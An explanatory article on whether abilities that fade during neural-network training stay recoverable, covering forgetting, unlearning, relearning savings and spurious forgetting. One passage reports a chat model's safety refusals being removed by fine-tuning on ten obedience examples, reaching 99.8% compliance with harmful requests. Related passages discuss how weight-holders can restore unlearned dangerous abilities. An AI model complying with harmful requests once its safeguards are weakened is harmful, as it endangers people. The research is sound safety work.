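# Whether capabilities that fade during training remain latent and recoverable

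## What it means for a capability to fade, be suppressed or be erased

A neural network can learn an ability during training and later stop showing it. Everything a network has learned is stored in its *weights*, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Training keeps changing these weights, and a change that improves the network overall can stop it from doing something it used to do. The change may have erased the ability from the weights, or it may have left most of the necessary parts in place and altered only the final output.

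Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, describe a clean case of a capability fading. They trained a small language model (11.5 million weights) on web text and tested whether it matched pronouns to names. After "Sue cried because", the model should give *she* a higher probability than *he*, even though *he* is more common in the corpus. By step 925 (a step is one update of the weights), the model got this right on 94% of test items it had not seen in training. By step 3,500 of the same run, it got almost none of them right, though it still handled "Tom cried because" perfectly. Li and Sreedhar had removed nothing from the training text, and sentences in which a girl's name leads to *she* were rare but still appeared as often as before.

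The researchers found the reversal by testing *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during a run. Developers usually watch the *training loss*, a single number for how badly the model predicts its training text on average, but the loss curve showed no sign of the reversal. The model still predicted a pronoun where one belonged, but it had switched to the more frequent one.

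### Three kinds of loss

The pronoun rule faded while the training data stayed the same. Li and Sreedhar found the same rise and fall in the smaller members of Pythia, a public family of language models with published checkpoints, but no collapse in models with 410 million weights or more. Other abilities do fade in the 410-million-weight model. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that it reached 28% on a hard task at step 100,000 and then dropped to 4%. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measured the smallest Pythia's internal machinery for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time. The score for that machinery fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. In-context learning, the ability to solve a task from examples in the input, can also fade.

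Forgetting after the training data changes is the older and better-known problem. It is a risk of *fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of data. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment that made the problem famous. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network the 17 sums that add one to a digit, then trained it on the sums that add two. Within five passes over the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%, and after five more it was 1%.

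The remaining kind, *unlearning*, is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model deliberately while leaving the rest intact, though people use the word loosely. *Position* (2026), a position paper on the term, proposes reserving it for methods whose result is approximately equivalent to retraining the model without the unwanted data. By that definition, an unlearned model must also lose any useful ability it could have learned only from that data. A method that spares such an ability doesn't count as unlearning, though it may be a good editing or suppression technique.

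The causes differ: in the first case, the data still support the ability but something else outweighs it; in fine-tuning, the data no longer support it; and in unlearning, an optimiser pushes directly against it. You can't infer the condition of the weights from the cause, because any of these routes can leave an ability nearly whole or nearly gone.

### Suppressed, erased and partly dismantled

A *faded capability* is one that appeared in a network's behaviour at an earlier checkpoint but no longer does. It is *suppressed*, or latent, if restoring it takes much less effort than creating it in a comparable network that never had it, and *erased* if restoring it takes about as much. The comparison network, or *naive model*, must otherwise match the tested one.

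These definitions don't cover what happens inside the network, where an ability can also be *partly dismantled*, meaning that some of its parts survive but the whole doesn't work. This seems to be true of the pronoun model. It kept the construction, since it still put a pronoun in the right slot, but when Li and Sreedhar looked for the gender of the name in the network's internal activity at the point of prediction, the signal had decayed toward chance. In networks that keep the rule, a single attention head (a component that carries information from one word position to another) accounts for most of the behaviour. The collapsed networks had no such head. When Li and Sreedhar repeated the training with extra girl-name sentences mixed into the corpus, the head partly re-formed, but the behaviour did not come back, even when the extra evidence was three times as dense as the evidence in a corpus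 of children's stories where the rule survives without added sentences.

That failure does not prove erasure. Li and Sreedhar reject the word, but by "erasure" they mean the loss of the whole construction, which "Tom cried because" rules out. Their experiment also doesn't settle whether the rule was erased in the sense that relearning it takes as long as learning it for the first time. It varied how much evidence the corpus held, and did not compare how long the collapsed network and a naive one take to learn the rule.

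Suppression is a matter of degree, because the amount of training needed to recover a skill varies. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compared models that had once had a skill with models that had never been trained on it. In chess, the models without earlier training needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens (word fragments or, here, pieces of a game record) to learn the skill as the others needed to recover it. For ring closure in SMILES, a way of writing molecules as text, the factor was 4 to 11. The size of the advantage depended on how the skill had been removed and how far it had been reduced. Never having had a skill is also a matter of degree, since chess models that had trained on just 3% of the relevant examples later needed a quarter as much training as models that had seen none.

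The chess comparison also shows why one accuracy figure at one checkpoint is not enough to distinguish the two conditions. Both groups of models started with the same score, the share of probability they put on legal moves, but one group took at least five times as much to teach as the other.

A second problem with accuracy on the pronoun test is that it counts an answer as wrong whether *he* is slightly or much more probable than *she*. Li and Sreedhar therefore also measured the margin, the average difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. In the runs on the full web corpus, the margin ended at −0.52, which makes *he* about 1.7 times as probable as *she*. In other runs, they rewrote the children's stories so that girls' names never led to *she*, and the margin ended at −2.99, a factor of about 20. The rule fails in both sets of runs. The margin is more informative than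 accuracy, but it also describes only the network's current output and doesn't directly measure how much training the network would need to relearn the rule.

Whether a capability appears erased can also depend on when it is tested. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on new facts and saw recall of some old facts collapse and then partly return, even though the old facts never reappeared in training. Testing only at the lowest point would have suggested that those facts were lost.

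### The cost standard and what it leaves open

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a practical standard for removing dangerous abilities. Removal is complete when restoring the ability to the model takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never developed it. The paper calls this the gold standard but doesn't claim that current methods meet it, and notes that it is contested whether any of them removes knowledge from the weights. Methods that fall short can still be worthwhile, according to the paper, because anything that makes restoration harder lowers the risk, above all for closed models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

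This test is less demanding than equivalence to retraining. If a model were indistinguishable from one that had never seen the data, and that second model lacked the ability, restoring the ability in the first would take the same resources as creating it in the second. The reverse doesn't hold, because two models can be equally hard to teach one skill and still differ in many other ways. The test is useful because someone can run it without understanding the network's internals, and because it measures what a defender cares about, which is the resources an attacker would need.

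The effort needed to restore a capability can be measured in training steps, tokens, examples, money or expert hours, and a restoration can be low on one measure and high on another. Fifty training steps on examples that only a specialist could write would use little compute but a lot of expert time.

Whether a capability can be recovered also depends on who is trying to recover it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried to restore deliberately removed knowledge with methods that leave the weights unchanged or barely change them, such as quantization, which rounds the weights to a coarser scale. None of these methods worked, but retraining that updated the weights did. Someone who holds the weights could therefore recover knowledge that someone limited to typing prompts could not. For evaluations of dangerous abilities, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes matching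 the effort of a motivated bad actor, but says that how much effort is appropriate remains an open question.

The result of a relearning test also depends on how well the model must perform before the ability counts as restored. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a language model invented facts, weakened its recall of them through further training, and then taught it the same facts again. During this reteaching, the model's advantage on the old facts over comparable facts it had never learned was largest around the second update and had nearly disappeared by the sixteenth. A tester who accepts rough competence can therefore reach a different conclusion about the same model than one who requires near-perfect answers.

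### Savings

The standard becomes a number if one counts training steps to a fixed level of performance:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{N_{\text{naive}} - N_{\text{tested}}}{N_{\text{naive}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{naive}}$ is the number of steps that the naive model needs and $N_{\text{tested}}$ the number that the tested model needs. For example, if a naive model reached the target in 1,000 steps and the tested model in 300, savings would be (1,000 − 300) / 1,000, or 70%. Savings can also be calculated with tokens instead of steps. The five- to twentyfold gap in the chess models corresponds to savings of 80% to 95%. Near the top of the scale, a difference of a few percentage points represents a large difference in the amount of training needed.

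Savings of zero mean that the earlier learning gives no head start, so the ability is erased if the standard is how much training it takes to relearn. French reports nearly this result in rats. The animals learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again, and the switch back was no faster than the first switch. This is only suggestive, because the comparison was with the rats' own earlier switch and not with a group that had never learned the 40-second interval. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

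Savings can also be negative. If the tested model in the invented example needed 1,300 steps, savings would be −30%, meaning that its earlier training had slowed relearning. This could happen when training has taught the model a competing answer that relearning must first displace. Zhou gives weak evidence of this effect. Compared with teaching a fact from nothing, savings were about 18% for facts the model had once learned correctly and −5% for facts for which it had first learned a wrong answer. In two of the three training runs, however, the uncertainty interval around the negative figure included zero, so the slowdown may not be real.

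There is no agreed threshold between a suppressed capability and an erased one. At 90%, "suppressed" clearly fits. At 18%, neither word fits well, because the earlier learning has left a measurable trace but most of the training would have to be repeated.

### From forgotten syllables to forgotten sums

Relearning time was used to measure memory long before neural networks existed. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the method in 1885, using himself as the subject. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and then recorded how much less time he needed to learn them again. Relearning could still take less time when he recalled nothing from a list, so recall alone underestimated what he had retained.

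The terms for this gap come from a 1966 study by Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone. They had students learn lists of words grouped by category, then asked some to recall the words unaided and gave others the category names as cues. The students with cues recalled more. The other students must also have had the extra words in memory, *available* but not *accessible*. A cue that works shows that the memory is still there, while savings in relearning can reveal remnants too weak for any cue to bring out.

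Neural-network researchers observed the same phenomenon in the 1980s. Harvey and Stone (1995) trace the first observation to Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski in 1986. A year later, Hinton and Plaut (1987) explained it in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. They trained a network on 100 random pairs of input and output until it made no errors, then on 5 new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on only some of the original pairs, the others improved almost as much as the retrained ones early on, even when they retrained on just 10 of the 100. Because the pairs were random, the network could not infer one from another.

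Their explanation is geometric. The possible settings of a network with two weights form a plane. The settings that satisfy each pair to be learned lie on a line, and a network that has learned two pairs sits where their lines cross. Later learning moves it off that point in an arbitrary direction. A small step back toward the first line will then, more often than not, bring it closer to the second as well. The effect disappears if the two inputs have nothing in common, because the lines then cross at right angles. In a large network, each pair is spread over many connections, so retraining on a few pairs pushes all the weights back toward where they were. On this picture, later learning shifted all the old knowledge together rather than deleting it item by item.

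Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied Ebbinghaus's measure to McCloskey and Cohen's addition problems. They reproduced the collapse. After five passes over the twos, the network got an average of 2.8 of the 16 ones right. They then retrained it on the ones mixed with the threes, which it had never seen. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and to 97.5% after five.

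That does not prove the sums had survived, because the network did about as well on the new threes over those first five passes. The evidence for savings is that performance on the two sets gradually diverged over 25 passes, with significantly fewer errors on the ones. The ones were not simply easier, since a control network trained on both sets from the start learned them equally easily. Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence that a capability survived unless it is compared with how fast a naive model learns.

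Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that the forgetting was less catastrophic than it looked. This was fair for their network, but it did not hold in general. In 1999, French reported that later work had found forgetting that was not "shallow" in this way, and that most discussions of the problem by then included both what a network can still recall and how quickly it relearns the rest.

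## How long a capability survives after the behaviour has gone

A capability can remain in the weights long after the behaviour has gone, but not always indefinitely. The first thing to establish is therefore how much training has passed since the behaviour faded.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long the weights can preserve an unused ability. They taught small networks an artificial language, fine-tuned them on half of its rules, and recorded when the networks stopped using the other half and when they lost the ability to interpret it. The ability to interpret those rules lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps than their use did, and the two losses seem to have different causes.

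### The artificial language

Nobody knows exactly which rules a network has learned from ordinary text. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar from *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). Each sequence starts as a single symbol, the root. A rule replaces the root with an ordered pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols. The network receives only these 16 symbols, as tokens.

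The main version has 24 symbols. At each level, every symbol has six rules, which are interchangeable ways of writing it as a pair. The pairs are random but fixed. No pair belongs to two different symbols at the same level, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the root without ambiguity. Level 1 rules produce the visible tokens, and level 4 rules expand the root.

The network was a transformer, the type behind current language models, with 12.6 million weights. It learned to predict each next token in sequences from the full grammar, training for a million steps on 128 new sequences each. It saw only about one in 90,000 of the grammar's roughly 11 trillion possible sequences, so it could not have succeeded by memorising them. It learned the grammar's levels in order, from the bottom up.

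Luo and colleagues kept three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and generated the fine-tuning sequences from those alone. The training objective did not specifically penalise the deleted rules. The network also had no new rules to learn, because every fine-tuning sequence was already valid under the old grammar. Fine-tuning ran for up to ten million steps, ten times as long as pretraining and long after the network had adapted.

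### Use, representation and prediction

At each checkpoint, Luo and colleagues had the network generate 8,192 sequences and worked out which rules it had used. Before fine-tuning, the network used all six rules about equally often, so about half the time it used rules that the smaller grammar lacks.

They took a sequence written with kept rules and rewrote one part of it with a deleted rule for the same symbol, which left the correct prediction for the last token unchanged. They compared the network's internal activity on the two versions at the position where it predicts that token. A similarity near 1 means that the network still treats the two rules as synonyms. As a baseline, they measured the similarity after swapping in a different symbol. If the similarity for a deleted rule falls to this baseline, the network now separates that rule from its old synonyms as sharply as it separates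 two unrelated symbols.

They also measured the error in predicting the last token when deleted rules appeared only in the input. Each of these test sequences was generated with 15 rules, of which the four leading down to the last token were kept rules and the other 11 were deleted ones. A network can predict well here only if it can interpret rules that it no longer uses.

The network's use of deleted rules fell from one half to nearly zero at every level, starting at the bottom. Early in fine-tuning it produced some ungrammatical sequences, but these soon became rare, so it had switched to the kept rules rather than broken down. The internal similarity stayed close to 1 throughout this period and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. At about that point, the network also started to make worse predictions from inputs containing deleted rules. A linear probe, a simple classifier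 trained on the network's internal activity, showed the same pattern.

The representations for levels 1, 2 and 3 also began to decay at about the same time, although the network had learned those levels in sequence. This resembles Hinton and Plaut's account, in which later training shifts all the old knowledge together.

During the long middle period, showing the network the deleted rules did not bring them back into use. Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence from the full grammar, in which about half the rules were deleted ones, and let it write the rest. The network usually identified the symbol the first half stood for and wrote a fitting second half, almost entirely with kept rules. Much later in fine-tuning, when the first half contained deleted rules, the second half often no longer fitted it.

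### Why higher-level rules take longer to suppress

The behaviour did not vanish at every level at once. The time needed to suppress the deleted rules at level $\ell$ grew roughly as

$$t_\ell \propto m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$$

where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of rules kept for each symbol. Luo and colleagues explain this by working out how strongly the new data contradict the network's existing predictions.

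When a network learns to predict tokens, the first correction to its output is proportional to the difference between the probabilities in the new data and the probabilities the network currently gives. The strength of the training signal for a rule at a given level therefore depends on how large this difference is for that rule.

Suppose the next token is connected to the earlier part of the sequence through a shared ancestor $\ell$ levels up. Getting from one to the other takes about $\ell$ successive rule choices. With $m_{\text{keep}}$ options at each choice, there are about $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell}$ possible paths. The rules are random, so each path ends at a more or less random token, and a token's probability is the share of paths that end there.

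Some tokens come up much more often than others when there are few paths, but their shares approach 1 in 24 as the number of paths grows, just as dice results even out over many rolls. The typical deviation from an even share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of paths, so it scales as $1/m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$. The pretrained network's predictions deviate less because they average over more rules. The simple version of the argument ignores them, so the signal scales the same way. If halving the signal doubles the time it takes to change the output, suppression time grows as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$.

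With three kept rules, the formula gives √3, or about 1.73, for level 1 and 3², or 9, for level 4. Suppression should therefore take about 5.2 times as long at level 4 as at level 1 (9/1.73). If it took 100 steps at level 1, it would take about 173 at level 2, 300 at level 3 and 520 at level 4.

The simple version is accurate only when the kept rules are a small fraction of the original ones, and three out of six is not a small fraction. The full expression for the signal is

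$$\delta_\ell \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{v}\left(\frac{1}{m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell}}-\frac{1}{m^{\ell}}\right)}$$

where $v$ is the number of symbols and $m$ the original number of rules for each. With $m = 6$ and $m_{\text{keep}} = 3$, it makes the ratio between levels 4 and 1 about 3.8. Both figures are tiny compared with the differences in pretraining, where the corresponding theory implies that level 4 takes 6⁴, or 1,296, times as much data as level 1. Luo and colleagues think the difference arises because fine-tuning reuses the hierarchy that pretraining had to build.

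The measured curves for all four levels line up when the simple formula rescales them, including in grammars that start with eight or ten rules per symbol. But the derivation holds only for level 1. It assumes that the network's internal features stay fixed and that the first correction persists until the behaviour changes. Luo and colleagues tested the assumption of fixed features with a simplified network whose output depends linearly on changes to the weights. In this network, level 1 began to fade at the same time as in the real one, but the higher levels faded more slowly. Why the formula works for the higher levels is an open problem.

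### How the learning rate affects each loss

The *learning rate*, written η, sets how far the weights move in a step. Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, a standard method for updating weights, which rescales each change so that its size is roughly η whatever the strength of the signal. (A weak signal can then slow suppression only by getting a smaller share of each update, which the derivation above, done for unscaled updates, doesn't address.)

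If the updates to a weight keep pointing the same way, the weight travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point in random directions, most of the movement cancels out, and the typical distance is only η√t. The time needed to cover a distance d is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{d^2}{\eta^2}$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the time to disappear in the steady case and quadruples it in the random case. If a behaviour disappeared steadily after 1,000 steps and its representation disappeared through random changes after 100,000, halving the learning rate would extend those times to 2,000 and 400,000 steps.

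The experiments matched the steady case for suppression and the random case for representations. Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The curves for the use of deleted rules overlapped when plotted against ηt, and those for the representations overlapped when plotted against η²t. Swapping the two scalings removed the overlap. Late in training, the weights' distance from their pretrained values also grew as the square root of the number of steps.

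Luo and colleagues also tested whether the representations decayed because fine-tuning kept suppressing the deleted rules. They changed the training objective to ignore any wrong token once the network rated it about 3,000 times less probable than its top choice. The network's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed exactly as before, which rules out continued suppression as the cause.

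This slow drift has a mathematical basis. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) analyses stochastic gradient descent, a simpler relative of Adam, in networks where many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well. These settings are like the floor of a valley. Training takes about 1/η steps to come down the sides, where η is the learning rate. Random variation between batches then moves the weights along the floor over about 1/η² steps, because nothing there pushes them back. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to Adam over the same timescale.

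In this theory, noise can also move the weights in a consistent direction, toward flatter parts of the valley. The 1/η² scaling alone therefore doesn't show that the representations decayed through a random walk. The square-root growth in distance is better evidence for that.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, provide partial support from natural language. They trained models with 6 million weights on English and then on Spanish until the models reached a fixed level of performance. At low learning rates η, the number of steps needed was proportional to 1/η, and models trained at lower rates forgot less English. This would follow from the two scalings, because random drift over about 1/η steps covers a distance of about √η, which is smaller at lower rates. But Marek and colleagues measured forgetting by how badly the models predicted English text, which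 doesn't separate suppression from the loss of representations.

If the random-drift account is right, the damage to unused representations depends on the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps since the behaviour disappeared, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of it. For example, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 would do as much damage as a million steps at 0.00001.

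### Weight decay and a pull toward the old weights

Many training runs include *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step. Weight decay substantially changes the weights after about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. Luo and colleagues found that weight decay did not change the timing of suppression but could make the representations disappear sooner. The representations were lost after about 1/(ηλ) steps if random drift would have taken longer than that to destroy them. Otherwise, drift destroyed them first and weight decay made little difference.

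By contrast, pulling the weights weakly toward their pretrained values delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong enough pull preserved them for the whole run. The deleted rules still disappeared from the network's output as early as they did without the pull, and they did not return even when it was strongest. Suppressing them evidently takes only a small change in the weights, which the fine-tuning data can maintain against the pull. A network can therefore stop showing a behaviour for millions of steps and still keep the representations behind it, if something holds its weights near their pretrained values.

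### How relearning slows

The internal measurements indicate that something survives, but not how much training it would take to restore the behaviour. To measure this, Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout the fine-tuning and retrained each one on the full grammar. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules used at a given level, compared with 50% in the full grammar. For comparison, they trained the same type of network from random weights.

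After the behaviour disappeared but before the representations decayed, the networks relearned levels 2 to 4 much faster than a new network learned them, and the advantage was greater at higher levels. Judged by how much training it takes to recover them, the rules at those levels were suppressed. The advantage shrank the later relearning started. From the last checkpoint, after the representations had decayed, levels 1 to 3 took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, and only the root was still faster to relearn.

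Level 1 had negative savings at every checkpoint. A new network learns the bottom rules in very few steps, so relearning can save almost none, and a fine-tuned network must first undo its suppression of them. When a skill is this quick to learn, slow relearning is weak evidence of whether its representation survives.

Relearning also began to slow while the probe could still decode the deleted rules almost perfectly. Fine-tuning kept lowering the rules' probability long after the network had practically stopped using them, and retraining had to reverse the entire drop. Slower relearning can therefore come from deeper suppression as well as from lost representations.

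These curves come from a single run. The comparison network also started with no knowledge of the grammar, so it lacked the kept rules as well as the deleted ones. A network trained from the start on only the three kept rules would be a better comparison, and it would probably learn the other three faster than a random network does. Some of the head start in the middle period, and perhaps all of what remained at the root, may therefore come from knowing the kept rules.

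### Forgetting French

Luo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with natural language and a better comparison. They built a corpus of web documents in which each sentence appeared at random in English or French, using machine translation to supply the missing versions. They trained a transformer with about 34 million weights on this corpus for 100,000 steps, then fine-tuned it on English alone for another 100,000.

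Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped generating French. One test of whether it could still process French compared its internal activity on normal French sentences with its activity on the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became much more alike only after step 100, a sign that the model was losing the ability to represent what a coherent sentence meant. Its error in predicting English after a French passage also rose later than its error in predicting French. By the end, a relevant French passage helped the model predict English barely more than unrelated French sentences did.

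They then trained checkpoints on the bilingual corpus again and compared them with a model that had learned only English. The checkpoint from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Checkpoints from step 1,000 onward needed nearly as much training as the English-only model. Judged by the retraining needed, the model's French was suppressed at step 100 and close to erased by step 1,000, when fine-tuning had run for only 1% as long as pretraining.

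The English-only model learned French faster than a network with random weights because some of what it knew about English carried over. If the model at step 1,000 had been compared only with the random network, it would have appeared to retain some French.

Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, as did an English–Turkish version, whose languages share much less structure. The pattern also appeared without weight decay. However, Luo and colleagues did only one fine-tuning run per language, all at the same learning rate. The experiment therefore shows that two losses occurred at different times, but not that random drift caused the later one.

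### What remains uncertain for large models

The delay spanned orders of magnitude in the artificial grammar, while in the bilingual model most of the savings disappeared somewhere between steps 100 and 1,000. A tester can't infer from either figure how long a capability would last in a commercial model. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two published code models, the versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python files rewritten to follow a single convention for indentation or for formatting strings. They found a similar separation only "in limited cases", and losing a formatting habit is a much simpler change than losing a language.

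Spare capacity may be one reason for the variation. Marek and colleagues trained one small model on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000, then taught both Spanish while penalising changes to their earlier predictions. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one had little spare capacity left and could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. In a model like that, new learning may overwrite old representations directly, long before random drift would erase them. The artificial grammar experiment could not show this effect because the networks had nothing new to store. Networks trained on eight or ten rules per symbol kept their representations longer than those trained on six, but they had also trained for ten times as long and had larger weights, so the reason is unclear.

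How the model acquired the capability may also matter. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) report that early exposure to the relevant data helped capabilities survive later fine-tuning in models with 135 million and 1 billion weights. Two models could therefore show the same skill and lose it at the same training step, but differ in how long it stays recoverable.

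The kind of later training also differs. The main experiments narrowed the data to a subset of what the model already knew. They did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, or unlearning methods that deliberately disrupt the model's representations. They also did not cover cases like the pronoun rule, in which the training data still support the ability that fades.

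## When a lost capability returns without being retrained

Some lost abilities return while a model trains on something else, as the old facts did in Palit and colleagues' experiments. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *spurious forgetting* for a drop in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, on eight tasks in a row and saw its scores on earlier tasks swing widely. One task was to classify the tone of statements about financial policy. The model scored 71% just after learning it, 37% two tasks later, and 0% after the next task, a set of science questions. Guessing among the permitted labels would have produced a score above zero, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form. After it trained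 on arithmetic problems, its score on the financial statements rose to 62%. Its accuracy on the science questions, however, fell from 59% to 25% after one more task and was no higher at the end of the run.

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in a test set. After they trained it on ten examples that encouraged obedience, it complied with 99.8% of those requests. They then trained it on ten refusals of other harmful requests, and compliance fell to 0.8%. They took this as a sign that the safety training had survived. But they did not run the same retraining on a model that had never had safety training, which might also learn a good deal from ten refusals.

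### Task alignment and underlying knowledge

Zheng and colleagues describe performance as the sum of *task alignment* and *underlying knowledge*. They use "task alignment" to mean the ability to apply what the model knows to a particular task, not alignment with human values. The sum isn't meant literally, since a model that lacks either part will fail.

To separate the two, they trained a small language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birth city and employer. They then trained it to answer questions about people it already knew, which taught it the question format but no new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this stage.

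The researchers took checkpoints from throughout the run, retrained each one on half of the old questions for a single pass, and tested it on the other half. The two halves shared no facts, so the retraining could restore the question format but could not teach the tested answers. Accuracy after this retraining stayed near 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and was 96% at the end of the stage, 62,500 steps in. Almost all the facts had therefore survived. This is better evidence than fast relearning of the same facts would be, because a model that had never known the tested answers would have scored close to zero.

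The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as learning the old question task had, but the two tasks pulled opposite ways at that point, which suggests that the new training was undoing the old. When Zheng and colleagues kept the lower layers fixed during the last stage, final accuracy on the old questions was as high as 44%, compared with 11% when they didn't. Still, "task alignment" is mostly a name for whatever the retraining restores. It doesn't explain how training on new people could disable answers about old ones, or why some losses reverse without any retraining.

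### Facts that return while the model learns other facts

Palit and colleagues offer an explanation for factual recall. They also used invented biographies, but controlled which answers the old and new facts shared. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers in half, using one half for the 2,000 people in set A and the other for the 2,000 people in set B. If Boston was in A's half of the cities, for example, someone in A could come from Boston but nobody in B could.

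They trained an eight-layer transformer on A and B together until it recalled every fact. Then they fine-tuned it on 500 new people and never showed it A or B again. The new people's answers came from both halves in one version (set C) and only from the half that B used in the other (set B′). They measured recall as the share of facts for which the model got the first token of the answer right when prompted with phrasings held back from training.

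Fine-tuning on C caused ordinary forgetting, in which recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. Fine-tuning on B′ barely affected recall of B at first, but recall of A fell from 100% to 12% in about 50 steps. Recall of A then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, but later declined again and was 29% after 1,200 steps.

That transformer had only attention layers. In a version that also had the feedforward layers found in standard language models, recall of A fell to 53% at step 30, climbed back to 93%, then dropped to 73% by step 1,200.

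The recovery shows that the facts had survived, without any need to measure savings. The answers were random, so a naive model trained on B′ could not have learned where anyone in A came from. This inference is weaker for general skills, because later training data may unintentionally reteach a skill.

At the lowest point, the attention-only transformer retained a great deal of information about A. For 86% of the facts, it ranked the correct answer above all others in A's half of the answers, but it gave that answer only 12% of the time because it ranked answers from the other half higher.

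### How learning new facts hides old ones

To work out why, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network, an *associative memory*, that maps a key (the subject of a fact) to a value (its answer). Each key is a vector, a list of numbers:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the key of fact $i$, $\mu$ is a unit vector that all the keys share, and $e_i$ is a random unit vector specific to fact $i$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, questions about different people's hometowns share most of their wording, and this shared wording corresponds to $\mu$.

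The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a *hidden state*, rescales the hidden state to a fixed length (normalization), and multiplies it by a second matrix, the readout, to get a score for every possible answer. It outputs the answer with the highest score. The main simulations used $\alpha = 0.5$, with 128 facts in each of A, B and B′ and 32 possible answers.

Learning a new fact changes the first matrix, and this moves the hidden state of every fact whose key overlaps with the new one. Any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$, because their random parts are nearly perpendicular. The hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact therefore changes at a rate of roughly

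$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B$$

where the dot denotes the rate of change during training and $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error over the new facts, measured at their hidden states. (An error here is a direction in which the loss on a fact would rise, so training moves the hidden state the opposite way.) The right-hand side doesn't depend on which old fact it is. All the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed, and this movement is the *common shift*.

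The shift is large only if the errors on the new facts push in the same direction, as they do when the network starts on B′. The network initially spreads its guesses for the new people over both halves of the answers, but the correct answers are all in one half, so every error includes a push toward that half. With C, the correct answers are in both halves, so these pushes largely cancel.

As an example with invented scores, suppose the correct answer for one person in A is Boston, which scores 10. Its closest rival in the same half scores 6, and the top answer in the other half scores 7. If the shift adds 5 to every answer in the other half, that top answer rises to 12 and overtakes Boston. Boston still outscores its rivals in its own half, so the model has kept the information that distinguishes this person from others. For a person in B, the correct answer and its closest rivals all gain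 about 5, so the correct answer still scores highest.

The simulations matched this description. At the lowest point, the network recalled 17% of A, and 82% of its answers for A came from the wrong half. It still ranked the correct answer first within A's own half for 93% of the facts.

The collapse comes early because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each individual fact. The shared part of the errors affects every hidden state with weight $\alpha$, while a fact's own error affects its own hidden state with weight $1/n_B$, where $n_B$ is the number of new facts. In the simulations these weights are 1/2 and 1/128, a ratio of 64.

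### Why the shift reverses

After the rescaling, every hidden state has the same length, so a larger shared part means a smaller part identifying the individual fact. At first, this helps the network with the new facts, because their individual parts still lead to confident wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, their individual parts lead to the right answers, and a large shared part weakens them. Training then shrinks the shared part, which also moves the old hidden states back because they contain it too.

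Palit and colleagues express this as an equation for the length $s$ of the common shift. It assumes that the hidden states of all the new facts have a shared part of length $s$ and an individual part of length $\sigma$:

$$\dot{s} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\left(\sigma\,\bar{\gamma}_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar{\gamma}_{\text{ind}}\right)}{\left(s^2+\sigma^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

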